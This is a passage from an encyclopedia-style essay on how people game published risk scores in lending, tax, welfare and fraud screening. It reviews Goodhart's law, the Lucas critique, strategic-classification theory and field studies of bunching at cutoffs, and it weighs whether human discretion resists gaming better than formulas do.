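# Gaming of Fixed Risk Scores and the Case for Human Discretion

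## Risk scores, gaming and the argument for discretion

A risk score is a number that an organisation calculates from recorded facts about a person or firm to estimate the likelihood of an event such as a missed loan payment, an understated tax bill or a false insurance claim. Lenders, tax authorities, welfare agencies and fraud teams use risk scores to decide whom to approve and whom to investigate. When an organisation publishes its score, or seldom changes it, the people it rates can learn what affects the number and adjust their affairs to get a better one. Economists and computer scientists call this gaming. Some people see it as a reason to leave all or part of the decision to an official's judgment, while others think officials are easier to game than scores.

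### Scores, cutoffs and officials

A fixed score is a formula that stays the same over many cases. Its inputs are recorded facts, and its cutoff is the value at which the decision changes. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, describe the standard case in lending, where the lender multiplies each of a limited number of inputs x by a weight w, adds the results to get a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ, and approves the loan if s reaches the cutoff c. In the American mortgage market before the 2008 crisis, 620 on the widely used FICO credit score worked as a cutoff of this kind, because lenders could resell loans above it much more easily.

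A hypothetical lender gives an applicant 40 points for two years without a missed payment and one point for every $1,000 of yearly income. It subtracts one point for every percent of her credit-card limit she uses, and approves her if she scores at least 50. An applicant who has missed no payments in two years, earns $30,000 a year and owes $3,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit scores 40 + 30 − 30 = 40, so the lender refuses her.

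A tax authority might score returns in the same way, adding points for deductions that are large for the taxpayer's income and for figures that differ from an employer's report, and send returns above a cutoff to its auditors. An insurer might add points to a theft claim if the policy is less than thirty days old, and pass claims with high totals to an investigator. In these two cases a high score leads to scrutiny, so people with something to hide try to lower it. A dishonest taxpayer spreads invented expenses over several headings so that none looks large. A dishonest policyholder waits until day thirty-one to report a theft that never happened. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) note in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that authorities often cite tax cheats of this kind when they argue against disclosing their criteria.

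Discretion is an official's freedom to decide a case by judgment rather than by formula. A loan officer may have complete discretion, or only the power to overrule a score occasionally. The usual reasons for granting discretion may be good, but they have little to do with gaming and would apply even if nobody tried to mislead lenders. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) mentions data errors and unusual cases, where relying on a rule would be a mistake, and also the view that individual human judgment is morally superior to a formula and more legitimate.

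Officials and formulas also differ in what information they can use. Hard information consists of facts that people can record as numbers and pass on without loss. Soft information consists of impressions and local knowledge, which are difficult to record or verify. Liberti and Petersen treat these as two ends of a scale and point out that putting a number on something does not make it hard. A loan officer can rate an applicant's honesty at 3 out of 5, but the rating stays soft unless the next reader understands a 3 in the same way. With hard information, one person can collect the facts and another person, or a computer, can decide. Whoever gathers soft information usually has to make the decision too, partly because she may not know which of her impressions matter until she has to decide.

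### Gaming and improvement

Suppose that the refused applicant opens a second card with another $10,000 limit and doesn't use it. She now uses 15% of her total limit, her score rises to 55, and the lender approves her, although her debts and income have not changed. This is gaming, because she has changed an input to get a better decision without changing what the score is meant to predict. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) also uses borrowers who open or close accounts as an example. If she instead pays off $2,000 of the debt, she uses 10% of her original limit and scores 60. This is improvement, because she has also become a safer borrower.

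Strategic classification is the study of decision rules whose subjects change their inputs in response to the rule. Much of the early work treated every such change as an attack. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, objected that some of the effort people put into improving their scores is self-improvement, which an evaluator may well want to encourage. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) gives studying for an exam and building financial stability as examples.

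Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, made the distinction exact. Gaming changes the prediction and leaves the predicted thing alone, while improvement changes both. To judge a whole rule f, they compare averages:

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y],

where Y is the thing the rule should predict. If I(f) is above zero, the rule encourages improvement; otherwise it encourages gaming. The same act can count as either. Their example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, then an applicant who contributes more to please the company improves. If contributing is merely something that good engineers tend to do, she games. Past records may show the same correlation in both worlds, and Miller and colleagues prove that anyone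 who succeeds in designing a rule that encourages improvement must have solved a problem of cause and effect along the way.

Gaming in this sense can be harmless. If the applicant with the card in her drawer was always going to repay and the score underrated her, her manoeuvre corrects the lender's mistake. Cofone and Strandburg consider such corrections socially useful and reserve the word "gaming" for behaviour that wins people decisions they do not merit. The wider definition used here is useful because it separates what people do to a score from the effect on its accuracy, and the case for discretion depends on that effect.

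### Goodhart and Lucas

Most warnings about fixed scores draw on two ideas from macroeconomics. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the growth of the money stock to control inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had until then had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that July, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, traces Goodhart's law to his paper on Britain, where the authorities had changed their approach to monetary management in 1971. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart 1984),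 a reprint of that paper, calls the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy".

*Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account by Goodhart, describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Most people now know it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Robert Lucas supplied the analysis in 1976. His subject was the large statistical models with which economists compared government policies. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, wrote such a model as

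yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ).

The economy's next state depends on its present state y, policy x, random shocks ε, and a set of numbers θ that the economist estimates from past data and then treats as fixed. Lucas objected that θ summarises decisions that consumers and firms made with the policies of their day in mind. If the government changes its policy, they will decide differently, and θ will change.

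One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for investment. Economists had estimated its effect as though firms believed it to be permanent. But governments meant it to be temporary, and a firm that expects a credit to end has a reason to buy machines now. With Lucas's figures for the cost of capital and depreciation, a frequent but short-lived credit has about seven times the effect on investment of a permanent one. If the credit is off for five years on average and then on for one, the effect is about 4.5 times as large as that of a permanent credit. Lucas did not dispute that the models forecast well in the short run, but he argued that this success was no guide to what would happen under a different policy.

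A lender that builds a score from old loans is in much the same position. It estimates its weights on people who had no reason to care what share of their card limit they were using. Once approval depends on that share, some borrowers do, and the old weight may no longer fit. A good record on past cases cannot rule this out. Liberti and Petersen apply Lucas's critique to credit models in this way. Goodhart adds that authorities who have set a target like to show that they have met it, and may look away when those they regulate manipulate the result.

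Other parts of the analogy are weaker. Neither idea includes an estimate of how large the damage will be, and "collapse" may be far too strong for a score with several inputs that nobody can alter. A central bank was trying to steer inflation through the money stock, whereas a lender only wants to read its inputs, and the applicants try to influence them. Lucas's critique does not favour discretion either. He held that outsiders can predict how people will respond to a policy only when it follows a rule that everybody understands, and he therefore preferred rules to authority. He allowed that an official with discretion might do better than any rule, but thought that nobody could establish this from data.

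### The argument in four premises

Iakovlev (2026), in *Adversarial Elicitation*, gives a recent statement of the worry. A decision-maker who commits herself fully to a rule is open to exploitation by people who do not respond as she hoped, and some retained discretion may protect her. For risk scores, the argument needs four premises:

1. People know enough about the score to see which inputs would change the decision.
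2. They can move those inputs cheaply, compared with what the decision is worth to them.
3. When they do so, the score becomes less accurate.
4. A human judge in the same place would lose less accuracy.

Each premise can fail on its own. Premise 1 can fail even when a lender publishes its formula, because applicants may be unable to work out which changes would help them if the formula has hundreds of interacting variables. Premise 2 fails for inputs such as age or a past conviction. Premise 3 can fail even when everybody games the score. If every applicant added exactly 15 points with an unused card, the lender could raise its cutoff from 50 to 65 and approve the same people as before. Gaming becomes a problem when some applicants do it more than others, because the lender then cannot tell a sound borrower from one who is good at gaming the score.

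Cofone and Strandburg also list four prerequisites. The score must be imperfect enough to leave "wiggle room", the disclosed facts must be ones that people can change, changing them must be worthwhile, and the change must not make people more deserving of the decision. These roughly correspond to premises 1 to 3. The list includes nothing about human judges because their question is how much of a rule its owner should have to disclose.

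Premises 1 to 3 concern only the score. If they are all true, the lender has a reason to act, but it could hide the cutoff, drop the input, check it against other records or re-estimate the weights. Only premise 4 supports using human judgment, and it is not quite enough to establish the conclusion. Suppose that a score decides 80% of cases correctly before gaming and 72% afterwards, while an official whom nobody can mislead decides 68% correctly. The lender should still prefer the score, even though gaming makes only the score less accurate. It should hand the official the decision only if she would be more accurate than the score after people had done their best to manipulate both.

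### What "human judgment" bundles together

One reason an official might resist gaming better than a formula is that she can adapt. If she notices a run of applicants with new and unused cards, she can stop giving weight to card usage, which limits the damage described in premise 3. But a lender can also adapt by re-estimating its formula every quarter, and an official may keep the same habits for twenty years.

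Another answer is that she is hard to predict, so applicants do not know what to change and premise 1 fails. A formula can also be hard to predict if its owner keeps part of it secret. Liberti and Petersen observe that a credit-rating agency can conceal the line between an AA and an A, or can bring in soft information. Both make the rating harder to game, but only soft information requires a person's impressions. Unpredictability can also make decisions less useful, as with a coin toss, which nobody can game but which is useless for choosing borrowers.

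The remaining answer is that she uses soft information, which bears on premise 2 if a ten-year reputation is harder to fake than a figure on a form. Again, discretion is not the only way to use such information. Nineteenth-century American credit agencies collected the opinions of local merchants, lawyers and bankers about distant traders and reduced them to two ratings, one for wealth and one for general credit. Liberti and Petersen also describe a present-day international bank whose loan officers grade each client on subjective criteria. The bank then combines the grade with a hard score. Converting judgments into ratings loses some information. Conversely, an official who decides from the file alone may have full discretion but no soft information.

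It matters a good deal which property of a human decision-maker an advocate of discretion has in mind. The "human" in Iakovlev's model is bound by no rule and draws the best available conclusion from each report that reaches her. She decides only a minority of cases, but the chance of meeting her gives people a reason to send informative reports, which the automatic rule can then use in the other cases. She contributes only by responding to what people do, so a program that responded equally well could replace her, while a real official who was easily deceived could not.

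The rival claim is that real officials are easily taken in, or at least more easily than a formula. This is consistent with premises 1 to 3 but contradicts premise 4. An applicant can flatter, befriend, frighten or bribe an official, but not a formula. Even if she cannot alter her payment history, she can rehearse a convincing story, which is also an input to the official's decision and often an easy one to change. Liberti and Petersen point out that a long relationship creates a sense of mutual obligation between borrower and loan officer. This may make the borrower more reluctant to default, but it may also lead the officer to put "a thumb on the scale" when lending the bank's money. A bank can compare a stated income with a payslip, but it has no similar check on soft information such as an officer's report that a borrower is honest, so its managers may be unable to tell a well-judged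 exception from a favour to a friend.

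## How gaming makes a fixed score less accurate

Premise 3 of the argument for discretion is that gaming makes a score less accurate. In theory, most of the lasting loss of accuracy comes from differences between applicants in how much money or effort gaming takes and how well they understand the score.

### The strategic classification model

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, modeled the problem in a form that much later work has kept. They had spam filters and credit-card fraud in mind. A fraudster who knows what sets off a card company's alarm keeps his daily spending low and chooses his shops carefully. Earlier researchers had typically assumed the worst case, in which the adversary wants to do the filter's owner as much harm as possible. Brückner and Scheffer objected that a fraudster wants money, which is not the exact opposite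 of what the company wants, and that planning for the worst case can make the company too pessimistic. They instead described a Stackelberg game, in which the filter's owner commits to a rule and the adversary, who can see the rule, then does whatever serves him best.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, applied the idea to decisions about people. Their opening example is a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number predicts success at school. Books are cheap, and parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with volumes that nobody reads. The game has three steps:

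1. The decision-maker publishes a rule f, which turns any set of inputs x into +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). She knows what it costs people to change their inputs.
2. Each person sees the rule and moves from her true inputs x to the inputs y that give her the highest value of f(y) − c(x, y), where c(x, y) is the cost of turning x into y.
3. The decision-maker applies the rule to the altered inputs. She succeeds whenever her decision is the one that the person's original inputs deserved.

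The second step is the person's best response to the rule. Being accepted rather than rejected is worth 1 − (−1) = 2 to her, so if the rule would reject her, she finds the least costly change that gets her accepted and makes it if it costs less than 2. People whom the rule already accepts change nothing. The decision-maker wants the rule f that maximizes the probability that h(x) = f(Δ(x)), where h(x) is the correct decision about a person and Δ(x) is the inputs she ends up showing.

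The problem is that Δ depends on f, as Lucas's critique suggests. The model also doesn't allow for real improvement, because the correct decision depends only on the original inputs.

### Moving the cutoff

Suppose applicants with a true score of 60 or more deserve a loan, and there is one applicant at each whole-number score. The loan is worth 10 to anyone who gets it, and each point an applicant adds by gaming costs her 1. Applicants game the score even if they would only break even, so each is willing to add up to 10 points.

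If the lender sets the cutoff at 60, the applicant at 59 pays 1 to reach it and the applicant at 50 pays 10. The lender therefore approves everyone from 50 up, including ten people who do not deserve a loan. If it raises the cutoff to 70, the applicant at 59 would have to pay 11 for a loan worth 10, so she gives up. The applicant at 60 pays 10 and is approved. The lender now approves the same people it would approve if nobody could game the score.

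Raising the cutoff from 60 to 70 doesn't reduce the total spent on gaming. With the cutoff at 60, the ten applicants with true scores from 50 to 59 spend 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 between them. With the cutoff at 70, the ten applicants from 60 to 69 spend the same 55. The money is now spent by people who deserve a loan, and who have to game the score to get one, instead of by people who don't. The lender also can't tell applicants with true scores between 60 and 70 apart, since they all show a 70. This would matter if it wanted to charge the riskier ones more interest, but it doesn't change whom the lender approves.

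Hardt and colleagues prove that a shift of this kind works much more generally. They consider costs of the form

c(x, y) = max{0, g(y) − g(x)},

where g puts a price on each set of inputs. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of fifty books, and going back down is free. With costs like these, which they call separable, the decision-maker can do as well as any rule allows by accepting everyone whose inputs have a high enough price, with the cutoff moved up to allow for what people will pay. If each input has a constant price per unit, the weights in this rule are proportional to those prices. An input that costs nothing to change gets no weight, however well it predicted repayment in the past.

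The result depends heavily on the form of the costs. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that, with separable costs, moving between any two sets of inputs must be free in at least one direction. If one applicant has a high income and no savings, and another has a low income and large savings, at least one of them would have to be able to take on the other's finances at no cost, which is hard to believe. Hardt and colleagues themselves show that when costs can take any form, even finding a rule close to the best one is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists know of no fast method and doubt that one exists.

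They also tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They set the costs of gaming by judgment. A spammer can easily add words to a message, for example, but loses business by removing the web address. Against simulated spammers, their rule was more accurate than a standard one, even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) repeats this set-up with a different cost of gaming. A rule that ignored gaming classified 81% of unaltered reviews correctly but only about 54% once the simulated spammers had responded, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Since the researchers chose the costs and had every spammer respond perfectly, the drop shows how much damage is possible but is weak evidence of how much real spammers do.

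### Unequal ability to game

Now add a second group of applicants, again with one at each score, for whom each extra point costs 5. They would game their scores by at most 2 points to get a loan worth 10, so the right cutoff for this group alone would be 62. The right cutoff for the first group alone is still 70. If the lender cannot tell the groups apart, or the law forbids treating them differently, it has to choose one cutoff for both.

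| Cutoff | Mistakes in the first group (can add 10) | Mistakes in the second group (can add 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | approves 50–59 | approves 58–59 | 12 |
| 62 | approves 52–59 | none | 8 |
| 66 | approves 56–59 | refuses 60–63 | 8 |
| 70 | none | refuses 60–67 | 8 |

Raising the cutoff from 60 to 62 helps, but raising it further only trades one kind of mistake for another. A score of 66 could be a true 56 from the first group or a true 64 from the second. The lender can't tell how many points to subtract, so it doesn't have enough information to decide from the score alone.

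The lender does worse with this mixed population than it would if everyone could add 10 points, even though there is less gaming. If everyone could game equally, a single cutoff would sort applicants correctly, and the main harm would be the money they wasted. When some can game more than others, it becomes harder to infer their true scores from the scores the lender sees. A lender that wants to know whether gaming is ruining its score should therefore measure how much gaming varies between applicants with the same true score, which is much more informative than the average amount. The lender could also give less weight to the inputs that people game, and Frankel and Kartik calculate the best reduction, but this also gives up some information.

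Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove a general version of this. They call the group with lower costs advantaged and the other disadvantaged, and they count time, information and how much a given expense hurts as part of the cost. Their example is the SAT, the American college entrance test, where richer families can pay for test preparation courses and repeated attempts. However a college weighs wrongful acceptances against wrongful refusals, its best cutoff lies between the ones that would suit each group alone. Within that range, all the wrongful acceptances go to the advantaged group and all the wrongful refusals to the disadvantaged group. This happens even if the college has no prejudice and is only looking for the most accurate single cutoff.

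Hu and colleagues show that helping the disadvantaged group with its costs can backfire. In one of their examples, scores run from 0 to 1, and without a subsidy the college does best with a cutoff of 0.398. This sorts the disadvantaged group perfectly but wrongly admits advantaged candidates with true scores between 0.272 and 0.4. When the college can subsidize the disadvantaged group's costs, it does best by paying about 44% of them and raising the cutoff to 0.546, because these candidates can now reach higher scores. The new cutoff shuts out qualified disadvantaged candidates between 0.3 and 0.348 who used to get in. Those who still get in by gaming pay more than before, even after the subsidy, because they have to raise their scores further. The college is better off, but no candidate in either group gains and some in both groups lose.

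This example is constructed, so it shows only that a subsidy can harm everyone it was meant to help. Hu and colleagues find that a college can avoid this harm by offering the subsidy without changing its admission standard. They also find cases in which the college and both groups would all prefer that nobody could game the score.

### The burden on qualified people

Even a cutoff that sorts everyone correctly may be a bad one if qualified people have to pay a great deal to reach it. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this by what they call the social burden of a rule f,

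B(f) = E[the lowest cost at which a person can get accepted | she is qualified].

In the loan example with one group, the burden is zero at a cutoff of 60, because every deserving applicant gets in without doing anything. At 70, the deserving applicants below the cutoff bear a total burden of 55. A compromise cutoff of 65 wrongly approves the five applicants from 55 to 59 and puts a burden of 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 on those from 60 to 64. Raising the cutoff from 60 to 65 therefore prevents five mistakes and adds 15 to the burden, while raising it from 65 to 70 prevents the remaining five and adds another 40.

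Milli and colleagues prove that, under a broad range of assumptions about how hard it is for people to change what their records show, any cutoff more accurate than the one that ignores gaming puts a greater burden on qualified people. Milli and colleagues think the right cutoff will usually lie between the one that ignores gaming and the most accurate one, and that exactly where depends on the setting. After a natural disaster, for instance, the people who most need aid may find it hardest to change what their records show, which is a reason for a low cutoff, but an aid agency with a fixed budget cannot ignore false claims either.

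The burden also falls unequally. Milli and colleagues show that a higher cutoff widens the gap in burden between two groups if qualified members of one tend to start with lower scores, under a mild assumption about how hard it is to raise a score. The gap also widens if both groups start with similar scores but one finds it harder to gain points. They looked for the first pattern in 301,536 American credit scores, on a scale from 0 to 100 on which lenders typically required about 58 for their best rates. Black borrowers who went on to repay tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. A lender that raised its cutoff to counter gaming would therefore require more additional points, on average, from creditworthy Black applicants than from creditworthy white ones. The difference in scores comes from real data, but Milli and colleagues assumed how hard it is to gain a point and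 did not observe anyone gaming a score.

Advocates of discretion could cite this result, since an official who recognised a sound borrower would not need to make her raise her score to 70. But discretion helps only if the official can recognise her, and if persuading the official is easier for her than raising her score.

### People who misread the score

We have assumed so far that every applicant knows the rule and responds to it perfectly. Milli and colleagues doubt that people do this in practice. They mention romance novelists who traded tips in private chat groups on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. They suggest that a decision-maker might raise her cutoff gradually as knowledge of the rule spreads.

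Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, tested how well people respond to a score even when they know the exact weights. They asked 100 people in the United States to advise a relative who was applying to college. An AI system would predict the relative's chances from two or four inputs, such as a résumé and a cover letter, and a bar chart showed the true weight of each. Participants could divide ten hours between the inputs. Each of the first four hours spent on an input added 5 points to it, each of the next four added 2.5, and each further hour added 1.

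When the inputs had similar weights, 21 of 27 people found a best plan with two inputs, and 14 of 25 did with four. When the weights differed, only 5 of 24 found one with two inputs, and 1 of 24 with four. People usually went wrong by spreading their hours too evenly. With four unequal inputs, they gave the most important one 4.1 hours too few on average, and 18 of the 24 spent time on a LinkedIn profile when the best plan was to spend none. Some also favoured whichever input had the lower starting score, even when it carried no more weight than another.

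These results suggest that most people don't learn to game a formula with many unequal weights efficiently just by seeing it published. The task was hypothetical, though, and took about five and a half minutes. Real applicants have more at stake and can ask an adviser. The experiment also had no cutoff, and a person who wastes half her effort still raises her score. In the loan example, she might add 5 points where a better-informed applicant adds 10.

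For the lender, misunderstanding is another reason applicants differ in their ability to game the score. Suppose only a share p of the applicants at each score know how to game it, and the rest do nothing. With a cutoff of 60, the lender wrongly approves 10p people on average. If it raises the cutoff to 70 to offset gaming, it wrongly refuses the 10(1 − p) deserving applicants who didn't know they had to add points. If 30% of people game the score, the cutoff of 60 produces three mistakes and the cutoff of 70 produces seven. With these numbers, the lender should raise its cutoff only if more than half of the applicants would game the score.

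Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, call this error over-defense, in which the decision-maker guards against gaming that never happens and turns away people who qualify. They trace it to two habits that psychologists have found in other choices. People weigh losses more heavily than gains, and they judge an outcome against what they expected, so those who think they are far from the cutoff may not try. The opposite error, under-defense, occurs when people change their inputs more than a perfectly rational person would, perhaps because they overrate a small chance of success or fear rejection. Lv and colleagues propose a method that accounts for such habits, but to use it, a lender would have to know which ones its applicants have.

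Ebrahimi and colleagues show that a lender benefits from applicants' failed attempts to game its score when those who fall short are mostly unqualified. But when they are mostly qualified people who needed a few extra points to clear a raised cutoff, the lender would have done better with applicants who understood the score perfectly.

### When people can improve as well

Many recent models let applicants improve as well as game the score. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that a rule can encourage improvement only if some way of improving gives more for the money or effort it takes than every way of gaming. If 15 more points are enough to get a borrower a loan, and she can gain them by opening a card she never uses, she has little reason to pay off $2,000 of debt to gain 20.

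Time can change the comparison. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) considers people who face a series of decisions and keep part of any improvement from one to the next. Let c⁺ be the cost of gaining a point by improvement and c⁻ the cost of gaining one by gaming. Nobody ever improves, whatever the rule, if

(1 − βγ)c⁺ > c⁻,

where β and γ, both below 1, represent how much people care about later decisions and how much of an improvement lasts. Suppose that a point costs 3 to earn and 1 to fake. In a single decision, no cutoff can persuade anyone to earn it. If β and γ are both 0.9, the left-hand side falls to 0.19 × 3 = 0.57, and a well-designed rule may be able to encourage improvement. If they are both 0.5, it is 2.25 and the lender has no chance. The formula gives gaming no similar discount for lasting. That seems right for money that an applicant borrows for a day to make her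 bank balance look healthy, but too harsh for a spare credit card that stays open for years.

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* adds uncertainty about how much gaming or improvement will raise a score. In this model, gaming takes little effort, while improvement takes more but tends to raise the score further. People just below the cutoff game the score because a small increase will probably be enough. People further down improve if they can manage the effort, since gaming is unlikely to raise their scores enough. A lender that expects gaming sets a higher cutoff, and under the model's assumptions this leads to more improvement and less gaming by unqualified people. Qualified people game more, which is the burden that Milli and colleagues describe, but some unqualified people become better borrowers.

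By the same reasoning, a lender that lowers its cutoff for a disadvantaged group to equalise approval rates may weaken that group's incentive to improve its creditworthiness. In simulations based on real credit-score statistics, a lender that took people's responses into account could meet the same fairness standard and keep the incentive. The simulations assume that people respond as the theory predicts, so they cannot show how often real borrowers improve rather than game the score. A lender cannot learn this from the scores either, because a 20-point rise looks the same in both cases until the loans fall due.

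## How much borrowers, taxpayers, claimants and fraudsters game scores

Researchers have mostly measured gaming in real records by looking for cases that pile up beside a cutoff, or by comparing what people report with records those people do not control.

### Bunching beside a cutoff

Suppose a tax authority watches firms more closely once they report €6 million of yearly revenue. If firms ignored this, the number of firms at each revenue level would change gradually, even around €6 million. If far more firms than expected report just under €6 million and fewer report just over it, some have probably held their reported revenue down. Economists call this pile-up bunching.

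To estimate its size, a researcher sorts the firms into narrow bands of revenue and fits a smooth curve through the bands that are well away from the cutoff. The curve then predicts how many firms there would be near the cutoff if nobody reacted to it. If it predicts 100 firms in each band, and there are actually 130 in the band just below €6 million and 70 in the band just above, about 30 firms have moved. Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023), in *Searching for Smurfs*, a study of money laundering, add the surplus below the cutoff to the shortage above it:

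ζ = Σ_below (nᵢ − n̂ᵢ) + Σ_above (n̂ᵢ − nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the share of all cases in band i and n̂ᵢ is the share that the curve predicts. If nobody reacts to the cutoff, ζ should be close to zero.

Bunching at a cutoff can have causes other than gaming by the people being scored. Another rule may take effect at the same number. People may also have made a real change, since a borrower who pays off just enough debt to reach a lender's cutoff adds to the bunching just as one who opens a spare card does. Or the people who record the scores may have altered them, as happened with Colombia's poverty score.

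Gaming can also leave no bunching. *Vocational Training Programs and Youth Labor Market Outcomes* (2020) describes a training scheme in Nepal whose applicants could exaggerate on their forms to raise their scores. They could not aim for a score just above the cutoff, because the cutoff depended on every applicant's score and nobody knew it until the interviews were over. The training providers may have had a chance to alter scores after that. Bunching just above the cutoff would therefore have suggested that providers had altered scores, since exaggeration by applicants would have raised scores across the whole range.

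### Spanish firms and the tax inspectors

Since 1995 the Spanish tax authority has assigned firms with more than €6 million in revenue to a special unit, which has more auditors per firm than the rest of the authority, and better qualified ones. Tax rates and reporting duties are the same on both sides of the threshold. Revenue therefore works as a score with a single input, and a firm that stays below the threshold gets less scrutiny.

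*Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) examined the accounts of 285,570 firms with revenues between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007. It found clear bunching below €6 million, and estimated that firms close enough to the threshold to react cut their reported revenue by an average of €94,000, or about 1.6%. This average includes firms that did nothing. Firms that did react cut their reported revenue by between €276,000 and €520,000, or 4.6% to 8.7%.

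A firm can stay below the threshold by selling less or by reporting less than it sells. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez tried to tell these apart by comparing the spending reported by firms just below and just above the threshold. If the bunching firms had cut production, both materials and wages should have been a smaller share of revenue just below the threshold. Wages were a smaller share, but materials were a larger one. This suggests that some firms below the threshold inflated their material costs, which lowers their profit tax and value-added tax, and understated their wages, which lowers their payroll tax. The pattern is hard to explain by lower production alone, though it does not prove that any particular firm lied. Anecdotal evidence also suggests that some owners split one business into several companies to keep each of them small.

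### Poverty scores in Georgia and Indonesia

Many governments have no reliable record of what poor households earn. They send interviewers to ask about things such as roofs, livestock and appliances, and use the answers to predict each household's income or spending. This is called a proxy means test, and according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use one to target social programmes.

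McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024), in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, studied Georgia's welfare score, where a lower score means a poorer household and a larger benefit. A household with a score of 65,000 gets 30 lari a month for each member. Just above that score, it gets only a child benefit. A family of four loses 120 lari a month by crossing the line, and households near it live on about 288 lari (roughly $100) a month. A household that thinks its score is wrong can ask for a free new interview after a year.

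Scores from first interviews did not cluster around the 65,000 cutoff, but the latest scores, which include the results of later interviews, clustered just below it. About 30% of households that first scored just over the cutoff asked for another interview, compared with about 10% of those just under it. The share of households interviewed again on the agency's orders, for instance after a birth or a death, did not jump at the cutoff.

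To see which inputs had changed, McConnell and Millán-Quijano compared households that had asked for a new interview with households that the agency had chosen to interview again, all with first scores between 65,000 and 70,000. The households that had asked were more likely to have lost their livestock by the second interview. They also tended to report lower salaries and to say that they occupied a smaller part of their home. Some households may have sold their animals or hidden them before the interviewer came. Either would count as gaming, since selling an animal for cash doesn't make a family poorer.

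Two versions of the bunching method gave estimates that 11.4% and 13.3% of the households that should have been just above the cutoff were missing. A third estimate, based on records of who asked for a new interview and who gained from it, was 11.7%. McConnell and Millán-Quijano put the cost to the state at about 109,000 lari a month, or 25% of what it had initially been paying to households with scores between 65,000 and 70,000. This is a large share of the payments to a narrow band of households, not of the whole programme's payments.

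These figures may overstate dishonesty. Every proxy means test makes mistakes, and a household whose score is too high has much more reason to complain if the mistake has cost it 120 lari a month. Honest households just above the cutoff would therefore request more interviews than honest households just below it, and corrections would move some of them across. The changes in livestock are harder to explain this way, though a family that has become poorer may also have sold its animals. The households that reacted to the cutoff were also poorer than others nearby. About half of the requests led to a higher benefit, and some of the new scores may have been more accurate.

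In 2015 the Indonesian government sent interviewers to 25 million households, with 92 million members, to decide who should receive benefits. For an experiment reported in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) arranged for two extra questions to vary at random between the country's 34 provinces. In some provinces the interviewers asked whether the household owned a flat-screen television, and in the others they asked how many rooms it had. Separately, they asked either how many active SIM cards the household had in its phones or whether it had a modern toilet.

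Before the census, officials held meetings in every village and urban neighbourhood to explain that the answers would affect benefits. The government kept its formula secret, so households could not know that it left out the new questions. They also had good reason to expect the same questions next time, since 26 of the 29 asset questions in the 2011 census had come back in 2015.

About six months later, a separate national survey asked nearly 300,000 households about all four items. About 11% reported a flat-screen television. In provinces where the census had asked about televisions, the share was 1.7 percentage points lower than elsewhere, a drop of about 15%. A year later, there was no significant difference. The questions about SIM cards, rooms and toilets had no detectable effect on what people reported in either year.

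People almost certainly still had their televisions. For ownership to fall by 15% in six months, sales in those provinces would have had to drop by 61%. Banerjee and colleagues obtained sales figures covering 85% to 90% of the market, found no drop, and could rule out one larger than about 4%. They conclude that at least 96% of the fall was in reported rather than actual ownership. The phone companies' records showed no clear change in SIM cards either, although these figures were less precise.

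The television result is somewhat fragile. It is strong when Banerjee and colleagues adjust for earlier differences between provinces, but without this adjustment it is not statistically significant once they allow for having tested four items. It is also an indirect measure of gaming. They could not compare answers in the census itself, because half of the provinces had no question about televisions. Instead, they found that people concealed televisions from a later survey that had no effect on benefits, presumably because they feared that it might. People may well have concealed more in the census, which did affect benefits.

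Differences in what households knew help reconcile the two studies. Georgian households knew that they had narrowly missed qualifying for a payment, and they could try again. In Indonesia, only a small group of officials knew the formula, so a family that hid its television had to guess whether this would help. In both countries, households probably responded mainly by changing what interviewers saw or heard, and neither study suggests that many gave up things they valued to look poor.

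### Renting a credit history

Borrowers can easily find advice on raising their credit scores. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) mentions a Google search that suggested more than 50,000 websites contained the phrase "hack your credit score". This shows that people want such advice, but not whether the advice works.

One way of gaming credit scores that does work grew out of a rule against discrimination. An American cardholder can name another person as an authorized user, who may use the card but does not have to pay the bill. Since 1975 a Federal Reserve rule has required lenders to consider cards on which an applicant is a spouse's authorized user. The rule was a response to complaints from women who could not get credit because their joint accounts appeared only under their husbands' names. But the records generally did not show which authorized users were spouses, so credit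 score makers traditionally counted every such account in full, including the years before the user was added.

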